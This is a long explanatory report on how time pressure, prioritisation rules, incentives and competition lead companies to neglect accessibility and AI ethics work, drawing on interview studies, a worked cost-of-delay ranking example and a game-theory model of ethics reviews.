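The UX manager whose team lacked an accessibility representative did the job herself for about six months. She found nothing about accessibility in the product's requirements document, so she added a requirement that the first launch at least meet the company's mandatory criteria. She then borrowed testing help from another team, recruited engineers and kept reminding people. Eventually the lead programme manager found money for a formal role. The UX manager suspected that people "were just tired of me banging on about accessibility all the time". Her persistence worked, but a new product can develop a lot in six months, and another team might not have had anyone as persistent.

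Volunteers elsewhere in the company took part in red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix it. An affinity group for disabled employees collected feedback on products, met senior staff, and pressed for accessibility goals in the company-wide objectives and key results. Those goals could have the largest effect, because teams rank their work by such targets. However, disabled employees take on this work outside their official jobs, and a manager who gets it free has little reason to fund it.

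The research manager won over executives by promising a "curb cut" effect, named after the dropped kerbs that were meant for wheelchair users but also help people with prams. One practitioner whom Azenkot and colleagues interviewed used a similar tactic, asking colleagues about "eyes free" use instead of blind users. Appealing to wider benefits is a good way to argue for captions, which many hearing people like, but it does little for a feature that only a small group needs.

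An engineering manager whose team was using AI to make communication more accessible admitted that the team had shipped a product that was "not the most accessible tool". The manager said that seeing accessibility as a delay meant "leaving people behind" and wanted colleagues to stop treating speed and accessibility as opposites, but offered no method for achieving both.

### What accessibility professionals reported

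In 2018 and 2019, Azenkot and colleagues interviewed 30 accessibility practitioners at 13 large companies. Seventeen worked in central teams, six worked inside product teams, and seven promoted accessibility alongside another job. All three groups spent much of their time teaching colleagues. Several practitioners also built accessibility into shared components, such as buttons and menus, so that designers in a hurry would get it without extra work.

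One practitioner's team reviewed accessibility separately from general design. This took longer at first, but the practitioner said it cut the number of problems to fix later by 40 to 50 per cent. If so, skipping the review to save time may take more time overall. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from one advocate's account of internal studies.

Ten of the 30 practitioners held office hours, the service that the AI product manager later missed. The service may have declined, but the two studies also asked different people. Azenkot and colleagues asked experts what help they offered, while Moharana and colleagues mostly asked the people who needed it. An expert who runs office hours may not know how many teams have never heard of them. Pereira and Duarte (2025), whose work Moharana and colleagues summarise, also found that accessibility professionals had to do a lot of advocacy.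 Their participants reported a gap between complying with standards and meeting users' needs.

A larger survey suggests that these problems extend well beyond one company. For *Skill, Will, or Both?* (2025), Parthasarathy, Adler and colleagues surveyed 160 accessibility professionals in the second half of 2024. Three-quarters said their organisation's values aligned with accessibility, yet 52 per cent said its leaders gave accessibility a lower priority than other requirements, or no priority at all.

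The survey also asked about barriers, and respondents could choose several. Lack of awareness was the most common answer, chosen by 110 people, and 107 chose inadequate prioritisation "resulting in lack of time". Because that option describes lack of time as a result of low priority, the answers cannot show how many people would have blamed deadlines alone. Unwillingness to consider accessibility even when resources were available was chosen by 85 people, and a later release date would not fix that. These are specialists' opinions of their colleagues, and product managers might have answered differently.

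### What is new with generative AI

Accessibility standards lagged behind technology before generative AI. One of Azenkot and colleagues' participants had worked on virtual reality when no screen reader existed for three-dimensional space. Generative AI brought a larger change because a model's output varies. Testers can check a fixed set of screens against WCAG, but WCAG has no guidance on what a model generates. A chatbot can therefore have an accessible text box and still give insulting answers about disabled people. The team that receives complaints about those answers may also be unable to retrain the model.

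Moharana and colleagues argue that the pace of generative AI makes lapses such as the missing captions more likely. This is plausible, but they had no slower period or company to compare. Speed can also benefit disabled people. An image-description tool gives blind users an answer whenever they need one, but while a company decides which pictures the tool may describe, they have to find a sighted person to ask.

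## AI ethics staff negotiating with product teams at eight US companies

Ethics staff at technology companies rarely own a product, so to reduce a harm they have to persuade the team that does, usually before a release date they didn't choose. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat and colleagues asked 26 people who do this work at eight companies about these negotiations.

### The people interviewed

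The interviews were held by video call between February and July 2023 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. All 26 interviewees worked in the United States, half at three social media companies and half at five companies that mainly serve other businesses. Ten were product or project managers and nine were engineers, but the managers worked on AI ethics and did not speak for the product teams. Five of the 26 were contractors or volunteers.

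The researchers also accepted people who had left AI ethics work within the previous three years, because layoffs and turnover were common in these teams. Interviewing only current staff would have excluded some of the people whose teams had failed to persuade product teams.

The first author conducted every interview, labelled passages by topic, worked out how the topics were connected, and wrote a codebook defining each label. She and the second author then each coded the same ten interviews and discussed their differences until they agreed. The first author coded the other 16 alone. They did not calculate their initial rate of agreement because they wanted the discussion to produce ideas rather than a score. This method suits a study of how negotiations work, but it would be a poor basis for estimating what percentage of them fail.

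A bigger limitation is that the product teams didn't give their own account. A product manager might have described the same meetings as a series of vague requests from people who arrived late and didn't understand the product.

### Finding a product team and getting access

One participant's team had managers, engineers and designers but no product of its own, so its job was to find products to work on. Ethics staff relied on friendly colleagues to tell them what other teams were building. One manager said release dates were sometimes secret even from ethics staff. The product teams that agreed to work with them often included somebody with a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. Help therefore goes to the most willing teams, which aren't necessarily the ones building the riskiest products.

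Some product managers do not know that their company has ethics staff they could consult. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws mainly on 25 interviews, most of them with ethics workers, and about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. A director, given the pseudonym Siva, knew about his company's fairness team but had never felt a need to consult it because his launches already went through review. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in the algorithms of his part of the company.

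Even after a product team agrees to cooperate, the ethics staff need its data and a working version of the product. One ethics team that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about could not get access to the version customers would use, so it wrote its own programs to collect the product's output. At other companies, nobody fully understood a model because the people who built it had left.

All this uses up time before launch. Suppose an ethics specialist at the invented payments company has 12 weeks to examine the selfie check. If she spends four weeks finding out who is responsible for the face-matching model and two more getting a version to test, she has six weeks left for testing.

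### Why measuring is easier to win than mitigating

Companies often lack data on users' race or other characteristics, so some ethics staff measured harms using language, region or postcode as a rough substitute. A team at one social media company measured how much the service varied between individual users, hoping that less variation overall would also mean smaller differences between groups. Others added a fairness measure to the company's A/B testing system, which shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Engineers could then see the effect of a change on fairness next to its effect on the business.

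Product teams have little reason to object to any of this, because the ethics staff do most of the work and the product keeps its features and release date. But a mitigation, a change that reduces the harm, usually requires the product team to give up something, such as two engineers for a month or a feature it has promised to customers. The participants could talk at length about how they found and measured problems, but many admitted they knew little about what product teams decided afterwards. One said of a fairness measure in the testing system that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

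Product and ethics staff also have to meet different standards of proof. A product manager can forecast how many customers a feature will add by the end of the quarter, and the company will soon know if the forecast is wrong. The harm that a mitigation prevents is hard to quantify. Ali and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who had interned at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His job was to find evidence that failing to slow down harmful activity would cost the company more than slowing it down, but he never saw any that was strong enough.

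Measurement is still useful. The payments company cannot fix a gap in error rates it has never looked for, and if it finds one and launches anyway, its executives can no longer say they didn't know. But a company can collect fairness measures for years, and appear to be making progress, without changing a product. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a change exceeds the fairness limit and the company approves it anyway, which would show whether measurement influenced decisions. They do not report that any of the eight companies kept this count.

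### Three months before shipping

One applied scientist joined an effort to reduce harms before a major launch. The scientist summed up the instructions as "You have 3 months before we ship", followed by "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company already had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures.

In three months, a team could test the product, filter out some bad output and write clearer warnings, though it probably could not collect and label a large new set of training data. A longer schedule would have allowed a better product, but the second part of the instruction mattered more than the first because it meant that no discovery, however serious, could change the release date. Even if the company had allowed a year on the same terms, the scientist would have had no more power to stop the launch.

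This is one person's summary of what a manager said, and the manager may only have meant that the team should concentrate on what it could achieve. The same scientist also described a negotiation in which the ethics team partly succeeded. It wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered the feature exciting and wanted to sell it. The feature stayed, but the product team accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system, so the ethics team could bargain only over what the product team was willing to negotiate.

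### Short product goals and longer ethics work

Product teams typically worked towards goals two weeks to three months away, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. If the payments company needed five months to photograph a wider range of faces, the work would not fit inside any quarterly goal, so the product team could put it off every quarter. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend dividing ethics work into short pieces, which helps when each piece is useful in itself. A first batch of 200 photographs might be enough to reveal a large gap in error rates but would probably be too small to retrain the model.

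Late involvement makes the conflict worse. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when teams consulted them while still sketching a product, but teams often came to them after training a model, when they were about to release it. One worker, a philosopher by training, thought early consultation would remove most of the irritation, but he wanted to know why teams came so late. Some may have forgotten, but a product manager who expects unwelcome advice also has a reason to wait until it is too late to follow it.

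One ethics staff member in *Minimum Viable Ethics* found that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end, and so concentrated on fixes that were still possible at that point instead of recommending new data. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the product manager may never hear about the better, slower fix or be asked for a delay.

The quickest fixes often treat only the symptom. Before public demonstrations of some important new products, one company introduced a blocklist of terms that its systems would refuse to handle, which broke other systems at the company. The applied scientist's impression was that product teams would choose this kind of fix "9 times out of 10" when they left responsible AI staff out of the decision. Blocking words for particular groups of people can also do harm. If a chatbot refuses every message that contains the word "gay",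 it will block some insults but also stop a gay teenager from asking an ordinary question.

Some ethics staff insisted on the most important mitigations before launch and agreed with product teams to schedule the others for later releases. This is reasonable when the remaining faults are minor and easy to reverse. A few participants thought it was the only realistic way to release a new technology, since nobody can predict every problem. One was comfortable with a release that the company had clearly described as experimental.

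Ethics staff have the most bargaining power before launch. Afterwards, the product team has new goals, and postponed fixes have to compete with them. Participants at different companies recalled that staff had known beforehand about some of the faults in generative AI products that dominated the news after release. Ahlawat and colleagues do not say how many postponed fixes were eventually made, so it's hard to tell whether postponing them was sensible scheduling or a polite way of refusing them.

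A longer schedule would not protect ethics work from reorganisations. The intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months. Each such change can remove the colleagues who shared information and persuaded others to cooperate, and ethics staff then have to find new ways to work with product teams.

### Ethics as compliance or product quality

Ethics staff can seldom give orders, so they use arguments from people who can, and legal arguments were the most effective. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer said a regulation required something, that would override any disagreement among executives. A lawyer can describe a fine or lawsuit that managers already fear, without anyone having to agree on what fairness means.

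The other main argument was product quality. An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Many participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* sincerely saw their work this way, and they were often right. For example, a face-matching model that rejects customers because of their skin colour is both unfair and inaccurate.

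These arguments predate the generative AI boom. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) drew on fieldwork in the technology industry and interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at established companies or had made it a personal mission. One of them said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". The paper's main finding was that these "ethics owners" had to answer outside criticism of the industry while working within the beliefs that the critics objected to. People in the industry tended to believe that talented people rise to the top, that technology can solve social problems and that the market rewards the best products. A checklist or testing software is compatible with these beliefs, but a proposal to abandon a profitable product is not.

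Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product. It covers what the law requires or what improves the product for many users, and it expands temporarily when a scandal gives ethics staff more control. One manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get the work done when it involved a strong trade-off against product results and there was no near-term legal risk.

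Several concerns fall outside these limits. One team worked on explaining the company's systems to users until it moved to legal compliance. A participant said the work was now right for the company and its regulators, "and not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". An engineer on another team wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement, but the product team was sceptical because such a small amount of content would not affect its main targets.

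The quality argument is also of limited use for inclusive design because, like the "curb cut" argument, it is weak when few people are affected. At the payments company, accessibility law might help a specialist argue for the blind customer at the selfie screen, but it wouldn't help the man without a passport. If few people are like him, the quality argument won't help him much either.

Ethics staff who rely on arguments about quality may understand their limits and use them because they can win changes that arguments about justice would not. But a product manager who has heard only about quality for three years may reasonably conclude that a harmful feature with satisfied customers has no ethical problem.

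### Rewards, risks and jobs

Interviews from several years suggest that pay and promotion would discourage ethics work even if schedules were loose. At nearly all the meetings Metcalf and colleagues attended, ethics owners discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. They had not found an easy answer, and Moss and Metcalf (2020) later reported that the industry's usual metrics often could not measure the effect of ethics work.

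For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 and heard similar complaints. Interviewees most often described companies that acted only under outside pressure and had not made clear who was responsible. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some of them struggled to explain it in their performance reviews. Short development schedules contributed to the problem by leading product teams to ignore measures of long-term effects. But with more time, volunteers would still be doing work that their managers had not asked for and might not reward.

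An ethics worker called Dave told Ali and colleagues he had been advised early on that everything would change if the chief executive ever made ethics or fairness one of the company's main targets. Until then, he thought, quarterly goals would get in the way however much people wanted to do a good job. The researchers found three main obstacles: the priority given to launches, the difficulty of measuring ethics and constant reorganisations. Together these left individuals to take the risk of raising a problem.

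Dave eventually left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He feared that if a serious fault appeared near a launch, he would have to report it with nothing to protect him. Dave is white, and many interviewees said the pressure was often worse for colleagues from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, observed that the people most committed to the work tended to be those who had experienced discrimination. They were also often the least protected when they spoke up.

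Ethics staff also worry about losing their jobs. Several participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* lost theirs before the study or after their interviews. One said that executives could wipe out these teams' work "overnight". At one company a senior AI ethics employee lost a full-time job, and a colleague continued some of the work as an informal volunteer. Under financial pressure, some product teams that had cooperated stopped.

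This insecurity probably affects negotiations even when nobody mentions it. A specialist who expects cuts next quarter has good reason to choose small projects with visible results and avoid a fight over a launch. Rakova and colleagues noticed that some people's voices changed when they discussed ethical tensions or accountability, and a few described stress. By October 2020 some had left their organisations. The researchers did not establish why, and people in the technology industry change jobs often, so the departures alone are weak evidence that ethics work drove them out.

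### What had changed by 2026

The field has become more organised since these interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, up to August 2025. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and those who had were usually responding to a public incident or acting on one colleague's initiative. Studies since 2023 describe more jobs dedicated to responsible AI and established testing procedures, and some companies now include model documentation in employees' performance targets.

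Awareness of AI ethics has risen too. Most of this evidence compares different people in different years, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Lack of awareness is now a less plausible explanation for product teams ignoring ethics, although many practitioners still lack the training to do the work well.

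Priorities appear to have changed less. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, Deng and colleagues found mentions of companies giving responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners still had to work within schedules and budgets set by product or model teams, so some could check for bias only superficially. Even in studies from 2024 and 2025, people described large staffing differences between responsible AI and the main development work. The problem was worse at startups than at large companies, because startups were fighting to survive and usually had no dedicated responsible AI team.

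The three-quarters figure does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect ethics. Interviews were the most common method in the review, and they tend to over-represent people who care about the subject. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers were at Microsoft Research, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's failings, though they could have been generous about its progress.

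The strain on staff has continued. Deng and colleagues link burnout to understaffing, since people take on work beyond their formal roles to keep responsible AI going. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners, many of whom described weak enforcement of ethical standards and uneven support from their organisations. They often had to justify fairness in workplaces governed by deadlines, budgets and performance measures. Their intentions weakened as policies stayed vague and development moved quickly. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the accounts are similar to what Dave said about quarterly goals a few years earlier.

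Commercial pressure is not the only reason ethical concerns fail to shape AI systems. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026 about AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The interviewees came from law enforcement, companies, research and organisations that support survivors. They broadly shared an ethical purpose, but some concerns still failed to reach the systems they built.

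Part of the reason was that they had learned to notice different things in their professions. A system might treat certain features of an escort advertisement as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in advertisements by people who chose sex work. An investigator may see such an advertisement as a useful lead, while a support worker may worry that flagging it will draw police attention to someone who is not a victim. More time would not settle whose judgement the software should follow. The study is too small to show how much these differences contribute to the gap in ordinary technology companies, and some of its participants also worked for businesses. But it gives good reason to doubt that removing the profit motive would close the gap.

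### Should product managers have the final say?

Many of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed did not want to make the final decision. They thought their job was to provide accurate analysis, and that they lacked the background to decide how a product should balance competing aims. The applied scientist who had three months before a launch was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still said the product manager's authority was "ultimately" right, because a model also has to benefit its users at a reasonable cost.

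There is a good case for this view. A product manager has to consider everyone a release would help as well as those it might harm, and someone must be accountable for the result. An ethics specialist who could block any launch might be too cautious, because she would be blamed for a scandal but get no credit for a useful product. Delay can also hurt the people she wants to protect, such as blind users waiting for an image-description tool. And someone who knows how to measure an error rate does not necessarily know how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

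However, this case depends on the product manager weighing the harms fairly. Ali and colleagues found that people's promotions and careers depended on meeting launch deadlines and improving the company's chosen measures. An honest, well-informed manager in that position may still give too little weight to harms to people those measures don't cover, especially people who never become customers.

Rakova and colleagues discussed their early findings with 13 groups at a workshop on responsible AI, whose participants had a strong interest in the subject. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. One drawback is that if enough people can stop a product, someone will probably stop a good one. A veto could also increase the strain on junior staff like Dave, who already felt pressure to tell teams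 to cancel a launch when he was not senior enough to make that decision.

A more limited rule would leave ordinary decisions with the product manager. When ethics staff objected to a serious harm, the decision would pass to a senior person whose pay did not depend on the release date. That person would have to give written reasons for going ahead. The applied scientist's team might still have been overruled, but somebody with the power to move the date would have had to read its findings.

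## How ranking work by the cost of delay leaves ethics tasks undone: a worked example

A product manager can leave an ethics task undone for years without ever rejecting it, if something else in the backlog always ranks higher. One common ranking rule makes this easy. It divides the cost of delay, which is what a company loses for each week it goes without a feature, by the number of weeks the work will take. The team starts with the task with the highest score.

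### Where the rule comes from

The rule's name, "weighted shortest job first", comes from computing. Black Swan Farming's *WSJF* traces it to the 1970s, when computer time was scarce and operators ran the shortest jobs first. Donald Reinertsen, a product development consultant, later recommended weighting each job by its cost of delay. Scaled Agile's *Weighted Shortest Job First* explains the rule, which is now part of a framework for large software organisations.

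Black Swan Farming gives an example with three features. The first costs $1,000 a week to delay and takes five weeks to build, the second costs $4,000 and takes one week, and the third costs $5,000 and takes two. Building them in that order costs $69,000 in delay. Scoring each feature by its weekly cost of delay divided by its build time, and building the highest score first, reduces that to $27,000 for the same eight weeks of work.

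The arithmetic is sound. The first of two tasks delays the second, and the total cost of delay is lower if the higher-scoring task goes first. A proof from the 1950s extends this to a list of any length, provided no task depends on another.

Few teams follow the rule exactly. *Price Your Time* (2026) repeats Reinertsen's estimate that about 85 per cent of product managers do not know their projects' cost of delay. But a team that ranks by instinct probably also favours quick work with a visible return, so the calculation is a reasonable model of how it ranks work.

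### Why the team never starts the captions

Suppose a company sells a video-calling app without captions (the figures here are invented). It scores each task by dividing the weekly cost of delay, in thousands of dollars, by the weeks of work required. Captions would take three weeks, and each week without them costs the company $6,000 in lost subscriptions, so they score 2. A typical new feature takes two weeks and costs $20,000 a week to delay, so it scores 10.

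Building the captions first would delay the feature by three weeks, at a cost of $60,000. Building the feature first would delay the captions by two weeks, at a cost of $12,000, so the product manager sensibly chooses the feature. By the time it is finished, another feature with a score of 10 has arrived, and the same comparison puts the captions second again. The team would eventually reach the captions if the list were fixed, but it never will while such features arrive as fast as it can build them.

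If the deadline were later, the team would spend the extra weeks on the next feature and still leave the ethics tasks undone. Hiring enough engineers to work through all the features would help, at least until the product manager added more features.

Scaled Agile acknowledges that "critical big jobs might never get done" unless teams split them. Splitting the captions into three equal pieces would not help, because each piece would have a third of the value and take a third of the time, so it would still score 2. Splitting works better if one piece has most of the value. If English captions took one week and recovered $4,000 of the $6,000, they would score 4, still well below 10.

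Operating system programmers call this problem starvation, and they usually fix it by raising a job's priority the longer it waits. If the team added one point a month to the captions' priority, the captions would rank equally with the features after eight months. They would eventually get built, but deaf customers might reasonably object to waiting eight months.

### Counting what users lose

The $6,000 covers only the company's losses. Suppose that deaf users also lose $30,000 a week because they miss out on work or pay people to transcribe calls. The full cost of delay is then $36,000 a week, the captions score 12, and the team starts them next.

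The product manager could make this change alone, but might suffer for it because the team would spend three weeks on work that brings in $6,000 a week instead of building features that bring in far more. If the manager's quarterly target is revenue, senior managers would have to change the target too. Scaled Agile's formula can account for users' losses, since it combines value to users and value to the business in one estimate, which the "right stakeholders" make together. If none of them knows what deaf users lose, the estimate will probably be close to the company's $6,000.

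The US Department of Justice found a real split of this kind when it analysed its 2024 rule on the accessibility of state and local government websites and apps. It estimated that, over ten years, the rule would cost public bodies about $3.3 billion a year and bring users benefits worth about $5.2 billion a year. It expected public bodies to benefit too, for example from fewer lawsuits, but put no dollar value on those benefits. A public body that ranked its work by its own measurable losses would therefore have put accessibility near the bottom, even though the public as a whole would gain. *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) then delayed the benefits by postponing the compliance dates in April 2026, days before the first deadline.

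One weakness of counting users' losses is that a fair count must also include what users lose while they wait for the other features. If a new feature were worth just $5,000 a week to its users, its score would rise from 10 to 12.5, and the captions would rank second again.

The users' losses are also hard to estimate. Reinertsen (2011), in *Understanding the Magic of Lean Product Development*, reports that his clients' estimates of the cost of delay typically differed by a factor of 50 when they relied on intuition and by a factor of two after some analysis. Suppose guesses about the deaf users' losses ran from $4,000 to $200,000 a week. The captions would score between about 3 and 69, and the people in the meeting would probably settle on whatever figure the most senior person preferred. Analysis might narrow the range to between $20,000 and $40,000, for a score of about 9 to 15. The ranking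 would still be uncertain, because the captions outrank the features only if users lose more than $24,000 a week.

Some losses cannot sensibly be given a price. The Department of Justice described equality and dignity as central to its rule but did not try to value them in dollars. A company that thinks deaf customers are entitled to captions should not rank captions against a new set of animated backgrounds.

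### Making captions a condition of launch

Now suppose the company plans a launch worth $40,000 a week and will not go ahead without captions. Each week without captions then costs $46,000, and the captions score about 15. The calculation no longer has to include users' losses, because the company itself would lose money.

Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) point out in *Optimal Development Path* that a simple ratio gives a task no credit for the valuable work that depends on it. The captions would still score 2 unless the product manager noticed the connection and added the $40,000. This oversight matters less for ordinary work. When they tested a similar rule on 373 past sprints from open-source projects, its ordering came within about 0.2 per cent of the best possible score on average, partly because the teams had recorded few dependencies.

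Captions also get less credit if other work is holding up the launch. If two more weeks of work had to follow them, the company would wait five weeks for its $46,000 a week. Together, the captions and the remaining work would score 9.2, and the next feature would go first.

Senior leaders or a legislature could impose the condition. A product team could also adopt it by adding captions to its definition of done. Scaled Agile's *Nonfunctional Requirements* similarly recommends treating qualities such as security and usability as "persistent constraints" on the backlog rather than ranking them. System architects often set these constraints with product managers and the teams.

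A condition works only if people expect the company to enforce it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an executive will grant an exemption. The launch then adds only $20,000 to the expected weekly cost of delay, the captions score about 9, and the team builds another feature first. With these figures, the same happens whenever the chance of an exemption is above 40 per cent. The product manager then reaches the launch date without captions and has a strong argument for an exemption, because waiting three weeks for them would cost $120,000. At the large software company described earlier, captions were missing even though they were officially required.

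### Two companies in competition

Executives who want to enforce such a condition may worry that a competitor will launch first. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to do an ethics review before releasing similar products. The profits below are again invented. They are in millions of dollars, with company A's first in each pair.

| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
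| **A skips** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B reviews, A earns 7 by skipping and 5 by reviewing. If B skips, A earns 3 by skipping and 1 by reviewing. Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by skipping, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had reviewed.

An expected penalty above 2 reverses this. With an expected penalty of 3, skipping earns A 4 if B reviews, less than the 5 it would earn by reviewing, and nothing if B skips, less than the 1 it would earn by reviewing. Both companies review, and neither pays the penalty. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $20 million. Lawsuits and lost customers also count toward the penalty. A company that underestimates its chance of getting caught may still skip a review that would have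 been in its interest.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield use a general version of this table to argue that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market already make unsafe products expensive for the companies selling them.

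A company could penalize its own managers for skipping a review, but if its competitor did not, the company would earn 1 while the competitor earned 7. This gives even a well-meaning company a reason to want a law that binds everyone. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which called for regulation requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition.

They also list changes that would make companies more likely to cooperate, including greater trust that others will do so. In this example, trust matters only if the profits change, because with the profits in the table above, A still gains 2 by skipping review even if it is certain that B will review.

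One such change would be a smaller advantage from being first. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may be weak, since later entrants can learn from the first company's research and mistakes, and some studies find that later entrants often do better. If a company that skipped the review alone earned 4 instead of 7, A would want to review as long as B did. But A would still lose by reviewing alone, so it would need to be more than two-thirds sure that B would review. A public commitment by B could then change what A does, if A believed it.

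The companies will also probably compete again. If each keeps reviewing only while the other does, a company that skips a review gains 2 once and then loses 2 at every later launch. Skipping therefore leaves it worse off unless it cares little about the future or expects to leave the market. This arrangement is hard to maintain because a competitor can see a launch date but not how careful a review was. Askell and colleagues compare two industry schemes for self-regulation and suggest that the one for American nuclear power worked better than the one for chemicals because a government regulator could monitor it and impose sanctions.

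The model leaves out a lot. Askell and colleagues note that, unlike in their own version, real companies can vary how thoroughly they review and may neglect safety unintentionally.

### Whether early review pays for itself

No penalty would be necessary if a review earned or saved a company enough to score more than 2. The money could come from extra customers, because accessible products often help people who are not disabled. The Department of Justice estimated that, once its rule was fully in force, about 56 per cent of the yearly benefits would go to people without the relevant disabilities, mostly as time saved. But a company can't easily charge for the time its users save. To match a feature's score of 10 on revenue alone, the captions would have to earn $30,000 a week, five times the original estimate.

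The other possible source is cheaper repairs. Deque, which sells tools for finding faults early, claims in *Calculate the ROI of catching accessibility issues early* that fixing an accessibility fault in a released product can cost up to 30 times as much as fixing it in the design. An accessibility newsletter had published a similar figure of 29 times, but A11y News later admitted in *The Cost of Accessibility Tech Debt* that this figure came from a curve for software faults in general.

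That curve is old. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of the effect to one book and its related works, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort needed to fix faults later. The median mistake in a product's requirements took 13 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 in system testing, a difference that could easily be chance.

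This is good evidence against a general 30-fold rule, but it does not show that late ethics work takes little effort. The data stop before delivery, so they do not cover a company that releases a product and repairs it afterwards. A fault that takes 13 minutes to fix is also very different from three weeks of missing captions. In addition, all the teams used the same development method, which emphasises early inspection and is promoted by the employer of two of the researchers.

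The cost of a late repair probably depends on what the team has to undo. Buildings give a rough comparison. The Center for Inclusive Policy's *Statistic of the Month* cites a study which found that accessibility adds 3 per cent to the cost of a new single-family home, but 21 per cent if the owner adds it later. For blocks of flats, the figures are 0.25 and 1 per cent. In software, engineers can often add captions without rebuilding the rest of an app, but a face-matching model trained on too narrow a set of photographs may need new data and retraining.

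Indika, Kazman and Peruma (2026) surveyed 110 app developers in 43 countries for *Practitioner Views on Mobile App Accessibility* and found that they typically tested for accessibility late in development. If repairs do take more work as time passes, the ranking rule makes the problem worse by lowering their score. Suppose that after a year of other changes to the app, captions would take six weeks instead of three. Their score would fall from 2 to 1, unless someone had counted the added work as part of the cost of delay.

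## Is time pressure the cause? Rankings, surveys and experiments

A designer who says she ran out of time for accessibility tests may really have lacked time, or her team may have given the tests such low priority that it would have skipped them even with more time. Interviewees rarely separate the two causes, so it helps to look at studies where participants weighed causes against each other or researchers varied how much time people had.

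### Sorting 39 possible causes

In July and August 2023, Gorichanaz asked 14 UX professionals in the United States why a product team might launch something that goes against user needs. Each participant sorted 39 possible causes, such as "politics between teams" and "scope creep", into five on-screen boxes ranging from very unlikely to lead to such a product (−2) to very likely (+2). Participants also picked out the least and most likely causes, which scored −3 and +3.

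The technique is called Q methodology, and psychologists have used it since the 1930s to study points of view. It compares each person's whole arrangement of cards with everyone else's, rather than averaging the answers to each question as an ordinary survey does. It then uses factor analysis, a statistical method for finding clusters, to group people who sorted the cards alike. The researcher calculates a typical arrangement for each group, identifies what its members have in common and names the group.

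Gorichanaz found five patterns. In Single-Minded Arrogance, someone with a clear but mistaken idea of the product refuses to change it. In Competing Visions, people disagree about what they are making and the designers lose influence. In Moving Fast and Breaking Things, teams put off research to an unspecified date. In Pragmatically Getting By, designers arrive after others have made the important decisions. In Sidestepping Responsibility, colleagues ignore the ethical side of the work. Gorichanaz then judged whether each pattern suggested a fast or a slow project.

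| Pattern | People defining it | Pace | Lack of time | Not doing research | Too little time or resources for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Minded Arrogance | 3 | Fast | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Competing Visions | 3 | Slow | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Moving Fast and Breaking Things | 2 | Fast | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pragmatically Getting By | 1 | Slow | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sidestepping Responsibility | 2 | Fast | −2 | 2 | 2 |

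The "lack of time" card never scored above 1, while "not doing research to understand user needs and values" never scored below 2. These scores are weaker evidence against blaming deadlines than they seem, because lack of time is one possible reason a team skips research. A designer who thought deadlines were the whole problem could still give skipped research the higher score, because it is closer to the finished product.

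A fairer test is to compare lack of time with other reasons. "Prioritizing business goals over user needs" scored 2 in Single-Minded Arrogance and 1 in the other four patterns, so it scored at least as high as lack of time in every pattern. The same is true of "stakeholders not seeing the value of user-centered design", which ranged from 3 down to −1. "Lack of ethical knowledge" did worse, with two positive scores and two negative ones. On this evidence, low priority is a somewhat better explanation than lack of time, and both are better than ignorance of ethics.

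### Fast projects that had enough time

Contrary to what one would expect, lack of time scored no higher in the patterns with fast projects than in those with slow ones. It scored 1 in both slow patterns and 0, 1 and −2 in the fast ones. The card about testing did score higher in the fast patterns, with 1, 2 and 2 against −1 and 0 in the slow ones.

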